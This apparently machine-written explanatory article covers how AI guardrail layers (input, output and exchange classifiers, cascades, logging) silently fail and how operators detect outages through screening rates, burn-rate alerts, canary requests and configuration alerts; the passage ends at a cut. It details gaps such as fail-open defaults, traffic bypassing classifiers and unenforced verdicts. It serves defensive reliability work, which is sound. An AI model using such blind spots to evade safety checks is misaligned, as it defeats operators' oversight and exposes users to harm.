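# Health monitoring and continuous-integration testing of independent guardrail layers

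## What guardrail layers are and how they stop working

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually put several safety mechanisms around each model. They train the model to refuse some requests. They run classifiers, which are separate models that score a message or reply as allowed or harmful. They also store conversations, search them later for misuse and close accounts. A guardrail layer is any single mechanism that can refuse, block or flag harmful use. Operators use several layers because every layer has misses (harmful items it fails to block), and another layer may catch them.

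A layer can stop working while the service around it keeps running, and users will rarely notice, because classifiers aimed at rare and serious harms hardly ever intervene. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier system for a month on live traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000, so the other 1,999 would have got the same answer without it.

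The two main ways to detect that a guardrail layer has stopped working are to monitor the health of the live service and to test each change before release. Companies have published a good deal about the layers themselves but much less about these alarms and tests. Much of what follows on alarms and tests therefore comes from general reliability engineering, and some of the examples are invented.

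### The path of a request

Suppose a user types a question about viruses into a chat app. In a fully guarded service, the question passes through roughly these stages, though a company may merge or omit some.

| Stage | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message, before the model answers | Block the request |
| Model with refusal training | The conversation so far | Refuse, or give a safer and more general answer |
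| Output classifier | The reply, as the model writes it | Withhold the reply or cut it off |
| Logging | Requests, replies and verdicts | Keep a record for later stages |
| Later review | Stored conversations | Report |
| Account action | The findings of the review | Block the user's future requests |

Unlike the other layers, refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it has no separate process that can crash and no call to another server that can time out. But it is incomplete. OpenAI tested this layer alone and reported the results in the 2025 system card for GPT-5 (the safety document that accompanies a release). The model responded acceptably to 92.1% of prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 95.7% of prompts that resembled risky production traffic. OpenAI says the other safeguards have to handle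 the rest.

An output classifier can check a whole reply before the user sees any of it, or it can check the text as it is sent and stop the reply partway. OpenAI says it may do either for people who use GPT-5 through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The second method gets text to the user sooner, but the user will already have seen whatever was sent before the reply was stopped.

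Logging doesn't block anything, but later review depends on it. Some of OpenAI's API customers have agreements that prevent the company from retaining the model's output. OpenAI still screens that output for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it finds, but if the screening failed, OpenAI would have no stored text to review.

Account action comes last and targets the user. OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to find and ban users who try to create such a threat, and it may notify the police in extreme cases. A ban does not undo the answer that prompted it. The findings can also affect earlier stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to refuse more broadly when it is talking to a user flagged as potentially high risk. If the flagging stopped, the model's refusals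 would become less strict for those users, even though the model itself had not changed.

### A real design, and what it leaves out

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a stack of this kind. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards across most questions in a field.

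In the report, the model's refusal training and real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs are the two kinds of layer that stand between a user and a harmful answer. Anthropic lists the other layers as ways to learn about a jailbreak that has already got past these two. They include offline monitoring, in which classifiers check traffic afterwards. These classifiers can outperform the real-time ones because nobody is waiting for the result, so the company can use more computation on each conversation. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires threat-intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. It tracks abusers itself too, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026.

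An outage is any period in which a layer does not do its work, whether or not anyone notices. A reporting layer cannot replace a blocking layer during an outage, because it acts after the user has the answer. Counting the bug bounty as another barrier in front of the user would therefore overstate how much protection is left when a classifier goes down. Even a fast repair takes time. In Anthropic's tests, training a new classifier against a known jailbreak took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, with further delays, sometimes of days, before the classifier reached production.

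The number of layers that could stop a request also depends on its subject. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 measures, it wrote that they were not meant to address problems unrelated to these weapons. Refusal training and whatever general-purpose detection Anthropic had might have stopped a request for help with fraud, but the weapons classifiers were not designed to.

Guardrails also vary by model and by user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) names Claude Sonnet 4 as the company's most capable model under only the lighter ASL-2 protections, which include refusal training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic also lets some manually vetted customers with a legitimate business need use models without the real-time blocking.

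So a request with no classifier verdict may be normal. To tell an outage from a permitted absence, an operator needs an up-to-date list of which layers belong on which models, for which users and on which surfaces. A surface is a route by which people or programs reach a model, such as an app, an API or a platform for contractors. In 2025, Anthropic committed to an inventory of its deployed models across surfaces, to check that it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response on each. It also said that it tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across surfaces.

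Later documents show the same basic stack with some changes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by August 2026 the company's generally released models still shipped with classifiers, and it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring of all tool-using work by the released model for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, whatever the user intended.

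The largest published change is in the real-time classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first reads the user's message alone, then reads the reply in batches as the model produces it. It reads each batch together with the message because some replies make sense only next to the question. In red-teaming, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts as the older pair of input and output classifiers (0.009 against 0.019). It could run alongside a separate output classifier, but they tested it alone because that was simpler. The change improves accuracy but has one drawback for reliability, because a single component now checks both the message and the reply, and a crash removes both checks.

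### Parallel layers and cascades

Layers are in parallel when each reads all the traffic and any of them can block. The older Anthropic design worked like this, with one classifier on every prompt and another on every reply. In a cascade, a later classifier reads only what an earlier one has flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a step that needed little computation threw out the vast majority of negative examples and left only the ambiguous ones for heavier computation.

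Cascades are attractive mainly because they reduce computation. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a closer check, not a refusal, so engineers can set that stage to flag exchanges on weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade put a small classifier in front of one about three times its size and sent about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. Their production version starts with a linear probe, which needs far less computation. As a language model writes, it computes large arrays of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. In their example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

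In the month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then compared a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier) with a threshold. Out of a million exchanges, about 945,000 would pass on the probe's score alone, about 55,000 would reach the classifier, and about 500 of those would end in refusal.

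OpenAI screens biology content with a two-tier cascade. A fast classifier first checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model identifies which part of OpenAI's list of biological threats it falls under, if any. That result determines whether the user may see the content. Both tiers cover user messages, calls to external tools and final replies. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and about 74% of what it flagged was about biology. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set.

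OpenAI's first-stage filter is meant to detect a topic, biology, while Cunningham and colleagues' is meant to detect jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's escalation rate should therefore rise and fall with how much people ask about biology, so a normal rate for one system would be a poor guide to the other. In both designs, later stages receive only what the first stage escalates. OpenAI's fast classifier missed 4% of biology conversations in testing, and these would never have reached the reasoning model, so a cascade offers less redundancy than its number of stages suggests.

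### Four kinds of outage

The simplest kind of failure is a crash or a timeout. Suppose the machines hosting an output classifier run out of memory, and every call to it goes unanswered for ten minutes. Error counts rise and response times jump. During those ten minutes, the service either serves requests without a verdict (fail-open) or refuses them (fail-closed).

A layer may also run with the wrong version or threshold. For example, a configuration change might raise a classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks, from 0.5 to 0.95. The classifier would still read and score everything, but it would block almost nothing. Thresholds are easy to get wrong because each is specific to one classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs by running each of their early systems on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and choosing the value at which it refused or flagged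 0.1% of them. A retrained classifier needs to be calibrated again, and operators do retrain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a new biology classifier for its Fable 5 model that blocks fewer harmless questions. Linear probes carry a similar risk. Their weights fit the internal numbers of one particular model, so if engineers updated the model without updating the probe, the probe would keep producing scores that meant little.

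Traffic can also bypass the layer. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026.

Finally, a classifier may reach the right verdict and the service may fail to enforce it. For instance, a programmer renames a field in the classifier's response, and the app, still looking for the old name, shows the reply anyway. Engineers sometimes leave verdicts unenforced on purpose. In a shadow deployment, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues used for their trial, a new system scores live traffic without affecting what users receive, so that its makers can see how it would behave. A layer left in shadow mode after its supposed launch would be in outage from the first day. Routing around a layer and ignoring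 its verdict are both forms of silent bypass, in which the layer is healthy but has no effect on the traffic.

Only the crash looks like an ordinary outage. Standard monitoring tracks whether a program is running, how many errors it returns, how long it takes and how busy it is. A classifier with a bad threshold looks normal on all of these measures. When a surface that carries 1% of traffic bypasses a classifier, the main visible effect is a 1% drop in the classifier's load, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation over a day. When verdicts aren't enforced, even the classifier's own log looks right, because it shows blocks at the usual rate. Users complain about refusals they did not deserve, so an operator will hear about a threshold that is too strict, but hardly anyone reports that a harmful request went through.

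The same gap affects published reliability figures. OpenAI lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers of its biology cascade. If that figure is the share of requests for which a tier returned an answer, it covers crashes and timeouts but misses the other kinds of outage, such as the app ignoring a tier's verdicts.

Operators also need paging and continuous integration for these cases. A page is an urgent automatic alert to the engineer on call. OpenAI's monitoring already pages people who can stop a workload when one of its Astra models appears to misbehave internally, and a missing guardrail layer could trigger a page through the same system. Continuous integration, or CI, automatically tests every change to code, configuration or models before release, so it is the natural place to catch a renamed field or a stale threshold. To test guardrails in CI, engineers need a probe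 set, which is a fixed, versioned collection of harmful and harmless prompts with the expected result for each. Probe sets are unrelated to linear probes. OpenAI's regression tests for Astra, which check the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, are a published example of a similar approach.

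## What a service does when a classifier gives no answer

When a classifier crashes or times out, the serving code (the program that passes each request to the model and its guardrail layers) must handle the request without a verdict. In a careful design, the serving code waits up to a time limit, may retry, and stops calling a classifier that keeps failing. If it still has no verdict, it applies a default, which allows the request in a fail-open service and blocks it in a fail-closed one.

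### From time limit to default verdict

The time limit has to be longer than the classifier normally takes, or the service will treat slow verdicts as missing, but a long limit keeps users waiting. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between apps and models, says a check with Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier from Meta, typically adds about half a second. The gateway in MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* waits five seconds for a verdict by default, and customers can choose any limit from one to 30 seconds.

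A retry helps with brief, random faults. If one call in 1,000 fails at random and the code repeats each failed call once, only one request in a million ends up without a verdict. In a sustained outage the second call fails too, and if the classifier is overloaded, retries add to the load. AWS recommends retrying immediately after a 503 error (service temporarily unavailable), with growing pauses between attempts. A 429 error means the customer has used up a quota, which refreshes on a 60-second cycle. Few users will wait a minute for a chat reply, so after a 429 the code might as well go straight to the default verdict.

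A circuit breaker is a software switch that stops calls to a failing component. Suppose a service receives 100 requests a second and allows the classifier two attempts of 15 seconds each. If the classifier stops responding, every request waits 30 seconds, and soon 3,000 waiting requests are using up memory and connections. A breaker that trips after 20 failures in a row would send later requests straight to the default verdict. It would let a test call through every few seconds and reset once the calls succeeded. In a fail-open service, though, a tripped breaker can turn a partial outage into a total one, because requests that the classifier could have scored also skip it.

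Programmers can choose a default verdict without noticing. This invented example is typical of ordinary error handling:

```
blocked = False
try:
    blocked = classifier.is_harmful(message, time_limit=2)
except AnyError as error:
    write_to_log(error)

if blocked:
    send(refusal)
else:
    send(model.answer(message))
```

The programmer added the error handler so that a classifier fault would not crash the app, which is normally good practice. But when the call times out, `blocked` keeps its starting value of `False`, and the message goes to the model. The code is fail-open, although the programmer never wrote an explicit rule for unscreened requests. Starting with `True` would make it fail-closed, also without an explicit rule. A better version would store one of three values (allowed, harmful or no verdict), so that the programmer had to write a separate branch for no verdict.

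By default, Mend's guardrail library behaves like the example. If a check fails to run, the request can continue, and the library records the failure in a field that the application can inspect. A strict setting raises the error instead, so that the application can refuse the request. TianPan.co's blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* gives an example of the opposite failure, in which a general-purpose error handler turns classifier timeouts into refusals, and every request fails for forty minutes while the model itself is working. The post presents this as a common pattern and doesn't name a company.

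### What vendors document

Microsoft runs a content filter on most of the models it sells through Azure, its cloud service. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* said that if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", which makes the filter fail-open. The response has the usual success code, and in Microsoft's example the model's reply also ends normally. The only sign of trouble is an error in the `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

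Microsoft advises developers to check for that error. An app that checks can withhold the reply, which makes the app fail-closed even though the filter is fail-open. If an app reads only the text, it will show an unfiltered answer as if it were normal.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, lets customers attach a guardrail to a model call or call the guardrail separately. The separate call, described in AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, returns whether the guardrail intervened. If the call fails, it returns an error code instead, and the customer's own software has to determine what happens to the message. Neither that page nor AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* specifies whether a failed check stops the reply when the guardrail is attached to a model call.

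MuleSoft's gateway makes the separate Bedrock call on a customer's behalf. By default it fails closed and returns a 503 error when the guardrail call fails or times out, but a switch lets the traffic through unmoderated. MuleSoft labels its sample fail-open configuration "High Availability" and shortens the time limit from five seconds to three. Together, these settings can let more requests through unscreened, because a verdict that takes four seconds would arrive too late to stop the request.

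Databricks, a data and AI platform, uses language models as its guardrails. Its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, which covers a beta version as of May 2026, states that these guardrails are fail-closed, meaning that the gateway blocks the request if the guardrail call fails, takes too long or returns something it cannot parse. The parsing condition matters because a language model can run normally and still return a badly formatted verdict. The exception is Log, a trial setting in which a guardrail records its results without blocking anything. If a guardrail fails in this mode, the request passes through silently.

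Fail-closed behavior can also turn an administrative mistake into an outage. When a customer runs a guardrail on its own endpoint, Databricks runs the check with the permissions of the endpoint's owner. If the owner loses access to the underlying model, the guardrail calls fail, and the gateway would refuse every request that needed the check until someone restored access.

Some products have more than one setting that controls what happens when a classifier gives no answer. Cloudflare's customers choose an action for each hazard category. If a category is set only to flag content and the classifier doesn't respond, Cloudflare lets the request proceed without evaluation. DefenseClaw, Cisco's guardrail tool for AI agents, has one setting for a faulty response from its gateway and another for an unreachable gateway. Both are fail-open by default, according to Cisco's *Fail modes*, so if an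 operator set only the first to fail-closed, the tool would still fail open when the gateway went down.

All of this comes from the vendors. To confirm it, an operator would have to make the classifier unreachable in a test environment and see what the service does.

### What 99.9% availability costs

A classifier that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a service receives a million requests a day, spread evenly, about 30,000 requests would arrive during those 43 minutes. A fail-closed service would refuse all of them, and a fail-open service would serve all of them without that check.

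At the rate of one flag per 2,000 queries in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, a working classifier would have stopped about 15 of the 30,000 requests, some of them false alarms. Failing closed stops those 15 but also refuses the nearly 30,000 others that the classifier would have allowed. That may be justified for a classifier aimed at biological weapons, but it isn't for a profanity filter. Whether to fail closed also depends on how many of the 15 the remaining layers would catch.

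Each additional fail-closed layer makes the service less available, because the service can answer only when all of them are working. If the layers fail independently, their availabilities multiply, so two layers that are each available 99.9% of the time are both available about 99.8% of the time.

| Fail-closed layers, each available 99.9% of the time | Time when all are available | Minutes of refusals in 30 days |
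|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 43 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 86 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 129 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 216 |

The table does not include the model's own downtime, which adds to the total. If a single fault disables two layers at once, their downtime overlaps and the total is lower than the table shows. In a fail-open service, the last column would instead give the minutes when at least one layer was missing.

Hosted classifiers can fall well short of 99.9% uptime. Together AI, which rents out access to open models, offers Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's classifier. Maxim AI's *Is Together AI Down?*, which relays Together AI's status data, put the classifier's uptime at 99.493% over 90 days as of June 2026, which amounts to about 11 hours of downtime. Llama 3.3 70B, a model on the same platform that could write the answers, had 99.990% uptime and was down for about 13 minutes. A fail-closed service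 that combined the two would have refused requests for about 11 hours, almost entirely because of the classifier.

Maxim AI's page also listed no incidents at Together AI in those 90 days, so an operator who relied on incident notices would have missed the downtime. Another tracker, Pingoru, recorded at least one outage in that period. Its page *Meta Llama Guard 4 12B went down* (2026) says the classifier went down at 11:50 UTC on May 13 and the incident was over by 12:43. Pingoru doesn't give a duration, but these times suggest an outage of up to 53 minutes. Both trackers' accounts are second-hand.

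DigitalOcean's *Guardrails Service Disruption Impacting Customers* (2025) describes an incident in which the cloud provider's guardrails became slow. The company reported that its engineers had detected the delays by 20:07 UTC on December 2, 2025, and it warned of long response times for agents with guardrails attached. A fix had removed most of the problem by 23:21, and the company declared the incident resolved at 15:45 the next day. The record doesn't state whether any requests went unscreened. An uptime figure may still count a slow guardrail as available, but an app with a two-second time limit can't use a verdict that takes ten seconds.

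### Options between open and closed

When a classifier gives no answer, a service can switch to a backup instead of refusing every request or letting them all through unscreened. Databricks lets customers name a backup model, which takes over when the main one returns a 429 error or a server error. TianPan.co suggests cheaper substitutes, such as a small classifier on the operator's own machines, simple text patterns, or stored verdicts for prompts the service has seen before. These would miss more than the main classifier does.

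A backup also needs to avoid the fault that disabled the main classifier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference* (2025) describes an option that spreads guardrail calls over several regions, mainly to cope with peaks in demand. This should help when one region runs short of capacity, but not when the customer's own network connection fails. A backup from a different maker, on different machines, would cover more kinds of failure, but engineers would have to calibrate its threshold separately and test it regularly, because it would otherwise sit unused until an emergency.

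A service could also send requests to a less capable model while the classifier is down. In principle, a company that runs an older model under lighter protections, as Anthropic does with Claude Sonnet 4, could move users to that model when the weapons classifier for its best model fails. Users would get weaker answers but no refusals beyond those the older model normally gives. This is a design idea, not a documented practice, and it would work only if the older model had enough spare capacity for the extra traffic.

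An operator can also close only the riskiest part of the service. TianPan.co recommends weighing the harm from a missed block against the harm from a false outage for each part. A brainstorming tool might stay open while a payments agent closes. The same reasoning applies to topics and accounts, so a company might keep serving vetted customers and refuse biology questions from everyone else.

But a service can refuse requests on one topic only if it can still recognize that topic. A cascade can help if its first stage still works. If the larger classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' production design went down, the service could refuse only the 5.5% or so of exchanges that the linear probe escalates and serve the rest as usual. If the probe went down, nothing would pick out the risky exchanges. The operator would have to either send everything to the larger classifier, which probably couldn't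 handle the load, or fall back on something like account status.

The code should count every request that receives a default verdict, whichever option the operator picks, so that a monitor can page an engineer when the count rises.

### Streamed replies

A service that streams replies shows the text as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to return many verdicts on each reply, and any of them can fail to arrive.

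In Bedrock's default synchronous mode, AWS holds back each piece of the reply until the guardrail has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece at once, scans it in the background and blocks later pieces if it finds a problem. Microsoft also has an asynchronous filter and guarantees that the warning will come within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text. The user may already have read those words when the warning arrives.

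In synchronous mode, a missing verdict delays the text until the time limit runs out. The service then either cuts the reply off or continues without screening. In asynchronous mode, text keeps reaching the user whether the classifier has approved it or crashed. If a model writes 400 characters a second and the classifier has a five-second limit, the service will have shown 2,000 unscreened characters by the time the limit runs out, even if its policy is fail-closed. Engineers could limit this exposure by pausing the stream whenever it gets more than a set number of characters ahead of the last verdict.

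The interval between checks also affects how often a service interrupts replies. Bedrock's agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters unless the customer changes the setting, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for another gateway that uses Amazon's guardrails, says that a smaller buffer can stop a bad reply sooner but may need more guardrail calls. At 50 characters per check, a reply of 2,000 characters needs 40 checks. If each check independently has a 99.9% chance of returning a verdict, a strictly fail-closed service would cut off 3.9% of replies that long. With a check every 1,000 characters, it would cut off 0.2%. Retrying each failed check once would prevent nearly all of these interruptions, provided the failures were random.

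Some products don't screen streamed replies at all. MuleSoft's gateway passes them through unmoderated, even when the customer has turned on reply screening and left the fail-open switch off. The guardrail never receives the text, so no call fails and nothing triggers the default verdict.

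## How a monitor detects a missing layer and pages an engineer

Traffic that skips a guardrail layer, such as the streamed replies in MuleSoft's gateway, doesn't show up in error counts. To notice it, an operator has to compare what the layer did with what it should have done. Six signals can help, though each misses some kinds of outage. Most of the alert rules below are designs that apply general monitoring practice to guardrails. Traffic figures without a named source are illustrative.

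| Signal | Crash or timeout | Wrong version or threshold | Traffic bypasses the layer | Service ignores the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health check | Yes | Only if the check reports them | No | No |
| Screening rate | Yes, if the service fails open | No | Yes | No |
| Block rate and scores | Yes | Yes, if the shift is large | Only if much of the traffic does | Only if the app counts its own refusals |
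| Canary request | Yes | Sometimes | Only on the canary's route | Yes |
| Configuration alert | No | Yes, if someone changed a logged setting | Same condition | Same condition |
| Missing-data alarm | Yes, if the data stop too | No | Only if a whole surface stops reporting | No |

### Health checks

A monitor sends the classifier a short request, called a health check, every few seconds to confirm that it is running, so it can detect a crash within seconds. Response times reveal a slowdown earlier than health checks do. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its reliability engineering book, suggests tracking the 99th-percentile response time (the time within which 99% of calls finish) over a window as short as a minute, because a rise can be an early sign that a system is running out of capacity. If a classifier has a two-second limit, its operator might want a warning at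 1.5 seconds, before many calls time out.

A basic health check shows only that the classifier's program responds. Engineers can also have the classifier report its version and threshold and score one fixed message, which would reveal a wrong threshold. But this check goes straight to the classifier, so it can pass even when no user messages reach it.

### Counting unscreened requests

The screening rate is the share of served requests for which a given layer recorded a verdict. If a service answers a million requests in a day and its input classifier records verdicts on 990,000 of them, the rate is 99%. A drop can reveal traffic that bypassed the layer and, in a fail-open service, crashes and timeouts. In a fail-closed service, a crash leaves the rate at 100%, because the service doesn't serve requests that lack a verdict. The crash should instead cause a jump in refusals that sets off ordinary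 error alerts.

The count of served requests must come from a source that the layer does not control. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests bypass the classifier. The classifier scores all 990,000 requests it receives, so a rate calculated from its own log would be 100%. The servers that run the model would count the full million, because every answer requires them.

That count must also keep running when someone switches the layer off. The Next Web reports that a single flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms disabled both the blocking and the logging. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of the same name, proposes a separate service that issues a permanent receipt for each task before it starts. The receipt would record the task's ID and the configuration version, and an automatic check would later match receipts against logs.

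Operators need a separate screening rate for each layer on each surface. They also need to allow for permitted absences, such as when requests from vetted customers skip a classifier. The safest approach is to count every request without a screening record as unscreened unless the inventory lists an exemption. A new, unregistered surface would then show a screening rate of zero instead of being absent from the figures.

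Cascades and streamed replies need their own counts. In a cascade, the monitor should divide the number of verdicts from the later classifier by the number of exchanges the first stage escalated. In a streamed reply, the classifier may return a verdict on the opening words without checking the rest, so the monitor could compare the number of characters screened with the number sent.

The screening rate stays normal even if the service ignores the classifier's verdicts, so the monitor can compare the number of block verdicts with the number of refusals the app sent because of them. If the classifier issued 500 blocks in a day and the app sent 20 such refusals, most of the verdicts had no effect.

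### When a falling screening rate should page someone

A large service will lose a few verdicts to random timeouts every day, and paging an engineer for each one would be pointless. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its *Site Reliability Workbook*, explains how to page only when the losses are serious. An SLO, or service level objective, is a reliability target over a set period, such as screening 99.99% of requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.01% is the error budget. The burn rate measures how fast the service is using up that budget:

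burn rate = observed error share ÷ allowed error share

Here an error is a request served without a verdict. At a million requests a day, the target allows 3,000 errors in 30 days. A steady burn rate of 1 would use up exactly that allowance over the 30 days.

As a starting point, Google recommends paging someone when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the burn rate is 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for Splunk's commercial monitoring product, lists the same threshold. With a 99.99% target, the alert trips when more than 0.144% of the past hour's requests went unscreened.

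In a total outage, the unscreened share of the past hour's traffic reaches 0.144% after about 5 seconds (0.00144 × 3,600). If 1% of requests bypass the classifier, reaching that share takes 100 times as long, or about 9 minutes. At a million requests a day, about 60 requests would have gone unscreened by then in either case. Detecting a total outage would usually take longer than 5 seconds, because many monitoring systems collect data less often than every 5 seconds.

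Google also recommends a second page, for using 5% of the budget in six hours, which corresponds to a burn rate of 6. This table applies both rules to a service with steady traffic and a 99.99% target:

| Share of requests unscreened | Burn rate | One-hour alert trips after | Six-hour alert trips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 1% | 100 | 9 minutes | 22 minutes |
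| 0.1% | 10 | Never | 3.6 hours |
| 0.05% | 5 | Never | Never |

The lower rows show why engineers must set alerts for each surface. Suppose one surface carries 0.1% of the traffic and loses its classifier completely. Across the whole service, the burn rate is only 10, which is too low to trip the one-hour alert however long the outage lasts. A surface with half as much traffic would trip neither alert. Measured separately, either surface would have a burn rate of 10,000.

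Google adds a shorter window to each alert, so the one-hour alert also requires a burn rate above 14.4 over the past five minutes. The shorter window wouldn't delay either page in the one-hour examples, and it lets the alert clear about five minutes after the fault ends. Without it, the alert could stay on for most of an hour after the repair.

Separate alerts can be too sensitive on surfaces with little traffic. A surface with 1,000 requests a day gets about 42 an hour, so one timeout is 2.4% of the hour's traffic and produces a burn rate of about 240. Google suggests generating artificial traffic or grouping small services together, but warns that grouping can hide the complete failure of one service. Successful artificial requests can also hide errors that affect only real users.

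Engineers could instead set the alert to trip only after at least five unscreened requests within an hour. A total outage on this small surface would then page someone after about 7 minutes, while a single timeout would not. A fault that affected 2% of its requests, or 20 a day, would rarely produce five in one hour, so the operator could add a daily check that opens a ticket (a non-urgent alert for someone to handle during working hours).

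### Block rates and scores

A wrong threshold changes the block rate but not the screening rate. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial, one query in 2,000 was flagged. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would block about 21 an hour. If blocks were independent, an hour without any would occur by chance about once in a billion hours, so it would justify paging an engineer.

A surface with 1,000 requests a day would average only one block every two days. About two weeks would have to pass without a block before the probability of that happening by chance fell to 0.1%. Blocks also come in clusters, because one person may send dozens of similar requests, so the counts vary more than this calculation assumes.

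Scores provide more data than blocks do, because the classifier scores every request, including those it allows. If someone raises the threshold, the blocks disappear but the scores don't change. If engineers update a model without updating its linear probe, the whole distribution of scores will probably shift. The escalation rate in a cascade is useful for the same reason. A fall from the 5.5% in Cunningham and colleagues' trial to 2% would mean 35,000 fewer escalations per million exchanges, which is much easier to detect than a change in 500 refusals.

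A shift can also have a harmless cause, such as the planned retraining of the Fable 5 biology classifier at Anthropic. Operators need a new baseline after retraining, which they could get by running the new classifier in shadow mode before launch. Because a moderate drop is ambiguous, it usually warrants a ticket rather than a page. Google prefers simple alert rules to systems designed to learn their own thresholds.

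### Canary requests

A canary request is a known test prompt that a monitor regularly sends through the live service to check whether the service blocks it. Google calls this general approach black-box monitoring because it tests what a user would see. According to Google, only end-to-end tests can detect a response that has a success code but the wrong content. A reply that the output classifier should have stopped is one example.

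The canary, a test message that the classifier should block, should come from an ordinary account and enter through the same surface as a user's message. The monitor also has to check which layer blocked it. If the canary is a harmful prompt, the model may refuse it because of its training, and the test would pass even with the classifier missing. To avoid this, engineers can train the classifier to block a harmless nonsense phrase that the model would normally repeat. This tests whether the message reaches the classifier and whether the system enforces the verdict, but it reveals little about whether the classifier still recognizes real harm. The test can also pass falsely if a later review bans the test account, because the service will then refuse every canary even if the classifier is missing.

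Suppose a healthy service blocks 99% of canaries, and the monitor sends one canary a minute and pages an engineer after three failures in a row. In a total outage, the first canary fails within a minute and the third fails two minutes later. The monitor therefore sends the page two to three minutes after the outage begins, or two and a half on average, plus the time the service takes to reply.

The chance that three given canaries all fail in a healthy service is 0.01³, or one in a million. The monitor sends 43,200 canaries in 30 days, so the operator can expect about 0.04 false pages a month, or roughly one every two years. With 60 combinations of layer and surface, each with its own canary, the operator can expect about 2.6 false pages a month.

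This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. A network fault may last five minutes and make five canary runs fail. If one failure raised the next run's chance of failing to 50%, and the overall failure rate stayed at 1%, a single canary would cause about 54 false pages a month. Engineers should measure how failures cluster on the live service before they connect the canary to a pager.

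### Configuration changes and missing data

An alert on configuration changes can warn an operator as soon as someone switches off a layer, before there is enough traffic to show the effect. Palo Alto Networks' *AI safeguards were modified* describes a commercial example that uses AWS or Azure audit logs to report when a cloud account changes AI safeguards. The page advises investigators to find out which filters and models the change affected and to look for other unusual activity by the same account.

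By default, Palo Alto Networks rates such a change as "Informational", or "Low" if the modification is unusual, so it probably wouldn't page anyone. That is reasonable for a product whose customers routinely adjust their filters. The operator of a weapons classifier could page someone whenever a change without a matching approval disables a layer or raises its threshold. The alert would still miss a crash, or a renamed field in the app's code that left every logged setting unchanged.

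All these signals depend on data that can stop arriving. If the logging system fails, the screening rate may become blank instead of falling to zero, and a rule that pages an engineer when the rate drops below 99.9% may not respond to a blank value. A missing-data alarm covers this case by firing when an expected measurement has not arrived for, say, five minutes. Engineers should build the alarm's list of expected measurements from the inventory of models and surfaces, because a list built from past data would omit any surface that has never reported.

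The monitoring system can fail too. To guard against this, it can send a signal every minute to a separate system that pages someone when the signals stop. An engineer paged about a missing layer may not know at first whether the layer or only its logging has failed, and should assume the layer is down until a canary or another check shows otherwise.

### A routing fault that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how long a routing fault can escape ordinary evaluations. The postmortem concerns the quality of Claude's answers rather than safety filters, but misrouted requests can also bypass a guardrail layer.

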